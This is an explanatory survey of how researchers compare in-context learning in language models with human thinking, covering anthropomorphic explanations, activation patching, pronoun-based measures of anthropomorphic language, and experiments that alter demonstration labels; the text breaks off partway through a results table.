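# Explaining In-Context Learning by Analogy with Human Thinking: The Claimed Parallels and the Evidence

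## What in-context learning is, and what makes an explanation of it anthropomorphic

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task set out in its prompt, through examples or instructions, without any change to the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns input text into output. The term came into wide use after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3. People also pick up new tasks from a few examples, and many explanations of in-context learning rely on this similarity. How informative such an explanation is depends on its exact claim and on what the model does with its prompt.

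### A prompt and its answer

The prompt below follows the format of the experiments in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026). It lists comments about restaurants, each with an arrow and one of two labels.

```
They forgot our order and then overcharged us -> bar
Best pasta I have had in years -> foo
The fish smelled off and the room was freezing -> bar
Our server was lovely and the wine superb -> foo
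Never booking a table there again ->
```

Each of the four complete lines is a demonstration, a worked example with an input and its label. The last line is the query, the input that the model has to label. Neither "foo" nor "bar" normally expresses an opinion of a restaurant, so the model has to use the demonstrations to work out that "bar" marks the complaints. Fairly small language models can do this. In tests with twelve demonstrations and arbitrary labels, Gao and Gao found that Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, typically gave the correct label about five times the probability of the wrong one.

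The model receives the whole block as one continuous text. It returns a probability for every item in its vocabulary as the next piece of text, and "foo" and "bar" are just two of those items. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, put the procedure into a formula. Let $x$ be the query, $Y = \{y_1, \ldots, y_m\}$ the candidate answers, and $C$ the context, which holds $k$ demonstrations and sometimes an instruction. The model $M$ gives each candidate a score $f_M(y_j, C, x)$, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score:

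$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j \in Y} f_M(y_j, C, x)$$

In the restaurant prompt, $k$ is 4, there is no instruction, and $Y$ contains "foo" and "bar". The simplest score for a label is the probability the model gives it as the next word. The demonstrations enter the formula only as input and leave $M$ unchanged. This distinguishes in-context learning from fine-tuning, in which a developer changes the weights with further training, typically on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues used between 10 and 100 demonstrations in most of their "few-shot" tests, one in the "one-shot" tests, and only an instruction in the "zero-shot" tests.

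Some researchers define in-context learning much more broadly. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) count any use of earlier text that improves later predictions, even working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Under this definition, learning from labelled examples is a narrow special case, but most of the experiments concern it, and it is the easiest case to compare with a human learner.

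### What happens inside the model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights on a very large body of text so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The weights are then frozen for ordinary use. A prompt can change only the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing that text, so any link between complaints and "bar" would have to be in the activations.

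The dominant design for language models is the transformer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as a series of additions. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to it, one from its attention heads and one from a feed-forward block:

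$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{feedforward}_{\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another only through it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

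Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For the current position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. It then adds the weighted average of the content at those positions to the current position's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that separable computations determine which positions the information comes from and what information moves. Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately, so information about the earlier comments can reach the final arrow of the restaurant prompt only through attention heads. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 heads each. When engineers say that heads "read", "write" and "attend", they are referring to multiplications and additions, and the words imply nothing psychological.

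### Activation patching

Suppose a researcher finds an activation that is high for complaints and low for praise. This is only a correlation, and the model may not use the activation. Activation patching can test whether it does. The researcher replaces the activation in one run of the model with its value from another run and checks whether the output changes.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats the test for other parts of the model. Because the two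 prompts differ only in the landmark, the test does not pick out parts that deal with English grammar. Using saved activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the prompt's language.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, measures the effect of a patch by dividing the improvement it brings to the corrupted run by the performance gap between the corrupted and clean runs. In the landmark example, performance could be the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Say it is +4 on the clean Colosseum prompt and −4 on the corrupted Louvre prompt. If a patch from the clean run raises the corrupted run to +2, it has restored 6 of 8 points, or 75 per cent.

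Patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean values are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If an output requires both part A and part B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not recover the output, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it.

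For labelled sentences, Gao and Gao built "twin" prompts, identical token for token except in one span. When they replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two labels moved by 2.87 on average, compared with only 0.08 when the new sentence was of the same class. This shows that the change of class caused the shift, rather than the change of wording.

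Patching has well-known weaknesses. Some models contain backup heads that partly compensate when a researcher disrupts the usual ones, so an important head can look minor. A result also holds only for the kind of prompt tested, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different choices of method and metric can lead to different interpretations. Gao and Gao prove that one very broad patch, which replaces everything that later positions can take from the label tokens at every layer, must reproduce the other prompt's answer in any transformer, even one with random weights. Researchers therefore need narrower patches to learn where a model computes its answer.

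### Two ways to explain the same answer

One explanation of why the model answers "bar" is that it noticed that "bar" followed the complaints, worked out the rule and applied it to the new comment. This explanation is anthropomorphic because it attributes to the model a process that we know or suppose takes place in people. Anthropomorphism is usually defined more broadly. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) defines it as the attribution of human traits to technology and describes it as an automatic response that technical experts share. An anthropomorphic explanation may be true, but it borrows its content from psychology and still needs evidence that the same process takes place in the model.

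A mechanistic explanation identifies the model's internal parts and operations and shows by intervention that they produce the behaviour. In Gao and Gao's account, for example, some attention heads add information to each label token about the class of the sentence before it, and later heads copy the labels whose added information matches the query. A mechanistic and an anthropomorphic explanation can both be true of the same answer, since the mechanism might turn out to carry out a process that deserves to be called analogy.

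Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning should be called "learning". In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, the researcher Sewon Min argued that if learning means gaining an ability the model lacked before, it has to involve changes to the weights. On this view, a prompt only activates abilities the model gained in pretraining. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a model is meaningfully learning when it meets a truly novel definition in its prompt and then uses it to answer questions correctly. The dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, but experiments can settle whether demonstrations only pick out a task already familiar from pretraining (task recognition) or also supply a new input-label rule (task learning). Brown and colleagues deliberately left that question open when they popularised the term "in-context learning".

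### Same task, different procedure

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. The confusingly named computational level states what problem the system solves. The algorithmic level gives the procedure, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry it out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) illustrates the levels with the example of sorting a list of names. Bubble sort and merge sort are different procedures for that job, and either could be carried out by a laptop or by a person with index cards.

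Bubble sort and merge sort return the same sorted list, so an observer cannot tell from the list which one was used. Their running times would distinguish them, because on a thousand names in random order, bubble sort needs close to half a million comparisons and merge sort about ten thousand. Psychologists have long used this kind of behavioural evidence, especially reaction times and patterns of error, to infer procedures they could not observe.

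*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models. The problem the model solves is next-token prediction. Researchers can infer its procedure from systematic errors and study its implementation, meaning the network's units and weights, with tools such as activation patching. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between procedure and implementation. In one of their examples of a revealing error pattern, GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, and it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29. A person counting one by one would have no reason to find 29 so much harder. The gap is less surprising in a system shaped by next-token prediction, because 30 is more common than 29 in text.

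Different procedures could also return "bar" for the restaurant prompt. A model could form the rule "complaints take bar" and apply it. It could instead copy the label of the demonstrations most similar to the query, without forming a rule. Or it could rely on a distinction between praise and complaint already learned in pretraining, and use the demonstrations only to determine which label goes with each.

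### Three claims that need separate evidence

Someone who says that a model "learns from examples as people do" can be making at least three claims. The behavioural claim is that the model's answers match a person's, including the mistakes. The procedural claim is that the model reaches its answers by the same procedure a person uses. The mental-state claim is that the model has the state of mind the words imply, such as understanding the task or having realised what the labels mean. Writers easily shift from one claim to another because a single verb, such as "infers", can express all three.

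The behavioural claim is the easiest to test. Researchers give people and models the same items and compare their answers. A high model score alone does not show that the model behaves like people, because people might fail items the model gets right or make different mistakes.

Matching answers only weakly support the procedural claim, as the sorting example shows. Changing the prompt is a stronger test. If an experimenter scrambles the labels and the answers stay the same, that result counts against any procedure that depends on the pairing of inputs with labels. Mismatched errors also count against a shared procedure, although Ku and colleagues warn that an unlucky phrasing can hide a model's ability. Mathematical theory can show what a transformer is able to compute, or what an ideal predictor would do with the same prompt, but it cannot by itself show that a particular trained model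 works that way. Studies of a model's internals give the most direct evidence about its procedure, within the limits of patching.

All of that concerns only the model. Showing that a model and a person use the same procedure also requires knowing the human procedure, and for many tasks psychologists still disagree about what it is. Where the human procedure is uncertain, even a complete description of the model's circuits would not settle whether the two match.

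The mental-state claim requires a view about what mental states depend on, which no experiment on prompts or activations can provide. Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by this question. An analytic behaviourist requires only the right pattern of inputs and outputs. A computational functionalist also requires the right procedure. A biological naturalist holds that details of living tissue matter, so neither behaviour nor procedure would settle the issue. Their subject is consciousness, but anyone who says that a model understands its demonstrations faces much the same choice. That choice can affect the conclusion more than the data do. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories the assessor favours and how they read the evidence.

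## What researchers' own writing shows: the human parallels and why they appeal

Researchers writing about in-context learning have compared models with people from the start. Brown and colleagues began their GPT-3 paper by noting that people can usually do a new language task after a few examples or a simple instruction, while the language systems of the time mostly could not. Later researchers likened in-context learning to particular human processes, such as analogy or learning from mistakes. Their papers are good evidence of how researchers explain in-context learning but weaker evidence of how the models work, because an author can use a human word as a literal claim, a metaphor or just a source of ideas.

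### People as the benchmark in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting a model that needs no fine-tuning. First, a large labelled dataset is hard to collect for every new task. Second, a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn accidental patterns that fail elsewhere. Third, people do not need large labelled datasets. They can say whether a sentence describes something happy or sad as soon as they are asked, or give a third example of bravery after hearing two.

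Brown and colleagues also compared their test settings with the ways people receive tasks. They wrote that the one-shot setting, an instruction plus one demonstration, is closest for some tasks. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, commonly get a single example. The zero-shot setting, an instruction alone, is closer for other tasks, since a person asked to translate a sentence into French needs no example. But an instruction alone can be too vague even for people. Their example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which doesn't specify the format or exactly what to include. They concluded that the one-shot setting, and sometimes the zero-shot one, gave the fairest comparison with human performance, although they highlighted the few-shot results.

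In these comparisons, Brown and colleagues discuss how people receive tasks and how well they do them, but do not claim that GPT-3 does tasks the way people do. A footnote describes two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining, the model acquires a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which they call in-context learning, it applies those skills to the prompt. The footnote also explains that the terms "few-shot", "one-shot" and "zero-shot" are meant to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

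Later in the paper they treat the two possibilities as ends of a spectrum. They argue that translation must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words and using an invented word seem more likely to be learned from scratch. They add that it is not even clear what people learn from scratch. This complicates any comparison based on the number of examples, because both people and GPT-3 draw on what they learned before the demonstrations. An adult who sorts restaurant comments after four demonstrations has years of experience with praise and complaint, and GPT-3 was pretrained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

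### Analogy and step-by-step thinking

Dong and colleagues write in their survey that the key idea of in-context learning is "to learn from analogy". They list its similarity to human decision-making as one of its advantages, along with savings in computation. For the human process they cite a 1980 article by Patrick Winston, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT. According to a summary by Furcy (1999), the article aimed to propose principles sufficient for analogical reasoning and to describe a computer system that embodies them. In a companion memo, *Learning and Reasoning by Analogy*, Winston gives the example of using knowledge of water pipes to learn Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance.

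Winston started from human analogy, but a working program can show only that its principles are sufficient for the task, not that people use them, and still less that a language model does. Dong and colleagues also write, in the same introduction, that how in-context learning works remains unclear.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner defines analogy more exactly in *Structure-Mapping* (1982), as a mapping of structure from one domain to another. In Winston's example, water pressure corresponds to voltage and the flow of water to current. The relation between pressure and flow carries over to the circuit, but the wetness of water does not. If a model treated its demonstrations this way, its answers should depend on how each input relates to its label. Mismatched labels should make its answers worse, but a change of topic that preserved the relation should not.

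The restaurant prompt hardly requires analogy in this sense. The demonstrations and the query are all comments about restaurants, so the model doesn't have to map structure from one domain to another. Literal similarity, which Gentner treats as a different kind of comparison, might be enough.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced step-by-step thinking to the literature in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They ask readers to consider their own thought process when solving a maths word problem. For example, Jane gives 2 flowers to her mother and has 10 left, then gives 3 to her father and has 7. Their method adds steps like these to the demonstrations, and the model then writes its own steps before its answer. They admit that the model's text looks like an ordinary solution, but they chose the name "chain of thought" partly to convey that it mimics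 a person's thinking. An earlier version, *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), uses the phrase "a type-2 task", which refers to psychologists' distinction between quick intuition and slow, deliberate thought. The final version replaces it with "a complicated reasoning task".

When people reason in steps, they reach an intermediate result and use it in the next step. If models do the same, written steps should help most on problems that need several of them, and changing an intermediate result should change the answer. Wei and colleagues found support for the first prediction. Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but brought little or no gain on one-step problems. However, a less psychological explanation would also account for this pattern. Each result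 the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can make a series of easier predictions instead of one hard one.

Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought emulates human reasoning, but that this leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Two of them then announced the work on Google's research blog under the title *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (Wei and Zhou, 2022). That title presents as fact what the paper left open, though titles have little room for caveats.

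### Mistakes and schemas

Ordinary demonstrations contain only correct answers. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* that people also learn from wrong answers and can often put the lesson into words. They designed a prompting method to imitate this. The model first answers each demonstration's question 15 times, with some randomness to vary the answers. The researchers then show the model each wrong answer beside the known correct one and ask it to explain the error and state a general principle. They add these principles to the prompt with the original demonstrations. One principle, for questions that involve arithmetic, was to round only at the final step.

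On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic and logic, the principles raised GPT-4's accuracy from 72.05 to 79.55 per cent, but GPT-4-turbo gained only 0.2 points with the full set of principles and lost 3.4 points with a condensed set. In preliminary experiments, the method did not improve the performance of open-source models. The models wrote useful principles but did not follow them when they answered new questions.

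In people, learning from a mistake means working out what went wrong and acting differently afterwards. If the parallel holds, a principle drawn from the model's own error should help more than general advice of the same length, and a model that can state the lesson should also apply it. The second prediction failed for the open-source models, though people ignore their own advice too. A bigger difference is that the model's lesson exists only as text in the prompt. If the researchers delete that text, the model is exactly as it was before the mistake, whereas a person who has learned a lesson doesn't need it written down. Zhang and colleagues observe that machine learning has long relied on errors too, but in ordinary training the errors change the model's weights.

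The fourth parallel is with schemas, mental frameworks that organise what a person knows about a kind of situation and guide how they interpret new information. In a 1972 experiment, the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson found that people remembered a confusing passage about washing clothes better if they knew its topic. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on this research in *Schema for In-Context Learning*, whose first section heading states that learning in humans and language models "shares similar underlying patterns". They coin the term "schema dormancy" for cases in which a model can use a suitable reasoning template when told to but fails to do so unprompted. To overcome this, they have the model outline the problem, retrieve a reasoning template and a related example, and adapt the template before answering.

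Chen and colleagues also repeated the washing experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. When they added the words "Washing Machine", the model's attention heads spread their weights less widely and linked the new words to vague terms in the passage. They took this as confirmation that schema activation is a real mechanical phenomenon, but the result is much weaker than that. They measured attention weights, whereas Bransford and Johnson measured memory, so the experiments share no outcome. Any informative phrase is likely to change attention, and showing that the change affects the model's output would take an intervention such as activation patching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence of models forming high-level schemas is limited, and they briefly mention a separate parallel with human episodic memory.

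Because a schema leaves out details, it should be most useful when a new problem shares its structure with an old one but looks different. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on science, statistics and finance questions, and compared their method with a prompt that gave the same example with its reasoning written out. Their method did better overall, but its advantage was clearest when the example closely resembled the question, which one would not expect if the benefit came mainly from abstraction. But the method also coped better with examples from the wrong subject, which fits the schema account.

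### Counting human-like language in abstracts

Four papers cannot show how common such language is. For that, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, developed an automatic measure based on pronouns. English uses "he" and "she" mostly for people and "it" for things, so a sentence that portrays a model as a person should leave a gap that "he" or "she" fits. In an example from a lecture at Stanford, "The AI understands…" becomes "___ understands…". RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, then gives a probability for each pronoun in the gap. The sentence's score, $A$, compares the two kinds of pronoun:

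$$A = \ln \frac{h}{n}$$

Here $h$ is the total probability of "he", "she", "him" and "her", and $n$ is the total for "it" and "its". If $h$ is 0.06 and $n$ is 0.03, the score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. Most technical sentences score far below zero. The average in a random sample of 300 was −3.28, which corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of "it" or "its".

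To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand without seeing the scores. Sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. However, on the random sample the two agreed only moderately until they had discussed their differences and labelled the sentences again.

Ibrahim and Cheng adapted the score to classify whole abstracts, counting an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences about a model, system or network scores above zero. They report that among 158,847 computer science abstracts posted on the preprint server arXiv, the anthropomorphic share rose from 34 to 40 per cent between January 2023 and December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent. In 41,836 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing,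 the share rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022.

The percentages for 2023 and 2024 do not match the paper's graph, whose vertical axis runs only from 12 to 30 per cent, so none of the four values could appear on it. The graph may use a stricter count, which would give lower numbers, because its caption describes abstracts with more than one anthropomorphic sentence. But the same caption covers the ACL graph, which does match the text. The higher values are also doubtful because Cheng and colleagues had found language research to be the most anthropomorphic of the ten largest categories they studied. It would be odd for computer science as a whole to stand at 34 per cent in January 2023 when the ACL Anthology had only reached 11 per cent in 2022. Both the text and the graph show that the share rose and that it was higher for papers on language models, but the exact levels are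 uncertain.

Within the ACL Anthology, the three topics with the highest rates were interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems. Interpretability's rate may be high because models are the subject of the research, so the abstracts probably contain more sentences about models, each of which is another chance to score above zero. The same effect could account for some of the rise over time, as more papers came to be about language models.

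### What a pronoun test can and cannot detect

The score depends on how a sentence presents a model, even when the sentence doesn't mention people. Cheng and colleagues point out that "the model struggles" suggests a person far more than "the model's performance is poor" does. Their method doesn't need a list of forbidden words, so it can detect phrasing that nobody anticipated.

However, the measure does not account for a sentence's meaning. One high-scoring example from Cheng and colleagues is a news sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think". The models are the subject of "think" and "make things up", which are things people do. A low-scoring example describes AI models that can mimic human cognition, but there the models are something a company makes, which suits "it" better. The measure can therefore count a denial of anthropomorphism as anthropomorphic and miss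 a direct comparison with people.

Technical vocabulary also affects the results. "Learn" is one of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, although the two annotators had decided that learning patterns from data should not count. Ibrahim and Cheng found "train", "prompt" and "memorize" among the typical verbs in their own data, and acknowledge that some of these are just common in writing about language models. Cheng and colleagues call their findings a lower bound because RoBERTa's training text was full of human metaphors. But the count also includes false positives, so the true percentage of abstracts could be lower. The cut-off at zero is also new. Cheng and colleagues divided the sentences at the average score, −3.28 in the random sample, when they compared their scores with human judgement.

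The count would miss most of the explanations described earlier in this section. Dong and colleagues' sentence about learning from analogy is in their introduction, not their abstract, and it names none of the entities that Ibrahim and Cheng searched for. The count would also miss Brown and colleagues' footnote and Wei and colleagues' caveat about reasoning. The figures therefore show that a style of writing has become more common, but they do not measure how many researchers believe that models and people use the same procedure.

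### Why the parallels appeal

Models' use of language encourages the comparison. They train on text that people wrote and produce more of the same kind, including explanations, apologies and arguments, so the words for describing it are already familiar. Cheng and colleagues cite older research in which people treated computers as social partners while fully aware that the computers were machines, so people can use human terms without having any theory about the machine.

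Prompts add to the appeal of the human parallel because people can read them. The restaurant demonstrations would make sense to a new employee as well as to a model. Dong and colleagues describe demonstrations in natural language as an interpretable interface, which lets people add their own knowledge by rewriting the examples. But being able to read a prompt doesn't show someone the activations it produces. Cheng and colleagues describe a "double bind" in which human metaphors encourage misconceptions about these systems, yet the systems often work best when users address them as if they were people, for example by telling them to imagine being someone, so even a researcher who rejects the parallel may have to write prompts that assume it.

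Psychology also offers ready-made hypotheses. Schema theory already had decades of research behind it and a famous experiment, which Chen and colleagues could repeat on a language model by adding two words to a passage. A hypothesis about attention heads usually takes much more work to formulate, and testing it requires access to the model's internals. A borrowed hypothesis can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as researchers state what would count against it. For example, the claim that a model learns by analogy is of little use until someone specifies what should happen when the labels change.

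Finally, the parallels have led to methods that work. Ibrahim and Cheng credit anthropomorphic thinking with two major advances, chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. They accept that human cognition is a valuable guide for AI development, and recommend supplementing it with other approaches rather than abandoning it. But a method can succeed for reasons unrelated to the idea behind it. Ibrahim and Cheng suggest that chain-of-thought prompts steer a model towards the kind of training text in which people explain their solutions. If so, the resemblance to human reasoning comes from the people who wrote that text, and the method could work even if the model's own procedure were nothing like theirs.

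## Experiments that change the labels in the demonstrations

If a model learns a task from its demonstrations, its answers should change when the labels do. Experimenters can change only the labels, keeping the inputs, format and query the same, so any change in the answers must come from the labels. The first large experiment, in 2022, suggested that correct labels hardly matter. In later experiments, correct labels often mattered a great deal, depending on the model, the task and the number of demonstrations.

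### Four versions of one prompt

The table shows the restaurant prompt with four sets of labels. The query is again "Never booking a table there again".

| Comment | Correct | Random | Flipped | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They forgot our order and then overcharged us | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Best pasta I have had in years | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| The fish smelled off and the room was freezing | negative | negative | positive | bar |
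| Our server was lovely and the wine superb | positive | negative | negative | foo |

A learner who works only from the pairs should answer "negative" in the correct version, "positive" in the flipped version and "bar" in the invented one. In the random version this learner can only guess, because each label goes with one complaint and one compliment. Another learner might use the demonstrations only to recognise a familiar task, sorting opinions, and then rely on the labels' usual meanings. That learner would answer "negative" in the correct, random and flipped versions, and would have to guess between "foo" and "bar" in the invented one.

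Correct labels therefore cannot distinguish the two learners. Flipped labels distinguish them best, because the learners give opposite answers. Random labels are a weaker test, because someone who searches for a rule and finds none may sensibly fall back on the usual meaning of the words. High accuracy with random labels shows that a model can do the task without informative pairs, but not that it ignores them when it has them. Also, in a task with two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance.

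### The 2022 result: random labels cost little

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion. They report 12 models because they scored each one in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels after the query. The channel method puts the label first and compares how probable the query's text is after each label:

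$$\text{direct: } \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid C, x) \qquad\qquad \text{channel: } \arg\max_{y} P(x \mid C', y)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y$ is a candidate label, $C$ is the list of demonstrations, and $C'$ is the same list with each label placed before its input. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt, but the two largest models were tested on only six of the datasets.

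Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Performance also hardly improved with more than eight demonstrations, whereas in ordinary training more labelled data usually helps a lot.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from another body of text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points for most of the models they tested. When they replaced the labels with random English words, again paired at random, scores fell by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by no more than 2 with the channel method, which doesn't require the model to generate a label. Scores with only the inputs or only the labels were about as low as with no demonstrations.

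Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible labels and the format. They wrote that their findings suggest models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, but do if learning also includes adapting to the inputs, labels and format. They also predicted that in-context learning may fail on a task whose link between inputs and labels the model did not pick up in pretraining.

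Their paper also contains exceptions. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news, and it lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong. Several models scored with the direct method were barely better than guessing on many datasets, so they had little accuracy to lose.

### What the averages and accuracy scores hid

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets hides how much the datasets differ. They varied the percentage of correct labels, $s$, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy, $y$:

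$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$, which Yoo and colleagues call sensitivity, is the number of points of accuracy a model loses for each percentage point of labels that become wrong. Across 17 classification datasets, it was about 0.31. At that rate, random labels in a two-class task, which leave about half the pairs correct, would lower accuracy by around 15 points, far more than the 0 to 5 points in the earlier experiment. Part of the difference arises because Yoo and colleagues obtained their higher figure with the direct scoring method, which is more sensitive to wrong labels than the channel method.

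Sensitivity on individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. On a set of posts for detecting hate speech, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points higher with all-correct labels than with all-wrong labels. Some of this gap is unrelated to the pairing of inputs with labels. If one class is much more common than the other, corrupting the labels also changes how often each label appears, and models tend to favour frequent labels. Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on the imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and 0.308 for GPT-J. They also found that the tasks with very low sensitivity were mostly ones the models could hardly do.

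The effect of random labels also depends on how the demonstrations are chosen. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, selected demonstrations whose meaning was close to the query's, whereas Min and colleagues had drawn theirs at random. With these similar demonstrations, random labels sharply lowered performance on almost every dataset they checked. One would expect this if a model relies most on the labels of the demonstrations that resemble the query.

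Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it depends only on which label has the higher score. Suppose a model choosing between two labels gives the right one a probability of 0.95 after correct demonstrations and 0.60 after random ones. Its accuracy is the same, although it is much less certain. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured this effect using the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. For LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model they tested, random labels lowered it on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the average drop was 0.51. If the logarithms are natural, that is like multiplying the probability of the right label by 0.6. Smaller models that could do the task usually showed a drop too.

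Kossen and colleagues offer four reasons why the 2022 experiment found so little harm from random labels. It did not measure probabilities. Its main tests used no more than 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more harm with more demonstrations. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and random labels affect larger models more. Finally, some of its scores may have been close to chance.

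### Flipped labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped all the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the demonstrations should do worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With 16 demonstrations per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. With only two classes, every wrong answer matches the flipped label, so this model followed the flipped labels 77.5 per cent of the time. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent. GPT-3 models of every size fell only to about the level of guessing, so they gave the true labels less often but did not switch to mostly giving the flipped ones.

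Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meaning of labels emerges as models get larger, but their evidence that size is the cause is less clear. They classed all the GPT-3 models as "small", including the one with 175 billion weights, because the models behaved alike, and OpenAI had not published the sizes of text-davinci-002 and its relatives. Training evidently matters too. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never followed the flipped labels more often than chance, even though it was better than PaLM at using invented labels. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and did follow flipped labels.

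Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of the conclusion about size. In their experiments, small models did change their predictions when they saw flipped labels, and large models did not fully override what they had learned in pretraining. Models could follow the flipped rule more often than chance but remained less certain than with ordinary labels. This gap in certainty stopped narrowing before the prompt reached its maximum length. An instruction explaining the flip helped at first but eventually made no difference.

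In another test, Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through the prompt, or the other way round. Even after equal numbers of each, the model favoured whichever rule came later. They count this as a departure from an ideal learner that weighs all its evidence equally. It is weaker evidence that models differ from people, because someone who notices the labels change halfway might reasonably decide that the rule has changed.

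More recent small models also give mixed results. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, and concluded that such models cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. It is the probability, when the demonstrations have flipped labels, that an answer satisfies two conditions at once:

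$$P\big[\,f(x) = y^*(x) \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = \phi(y^*(x))\,\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y^*(x)$ is the true label and $\phi$ is the label swap. The swapped label always differs from the true one, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives the percentage of SST-2 reviews that four of the models gave the true label after different numbers of demonstrations with flipped labels.

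| Model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
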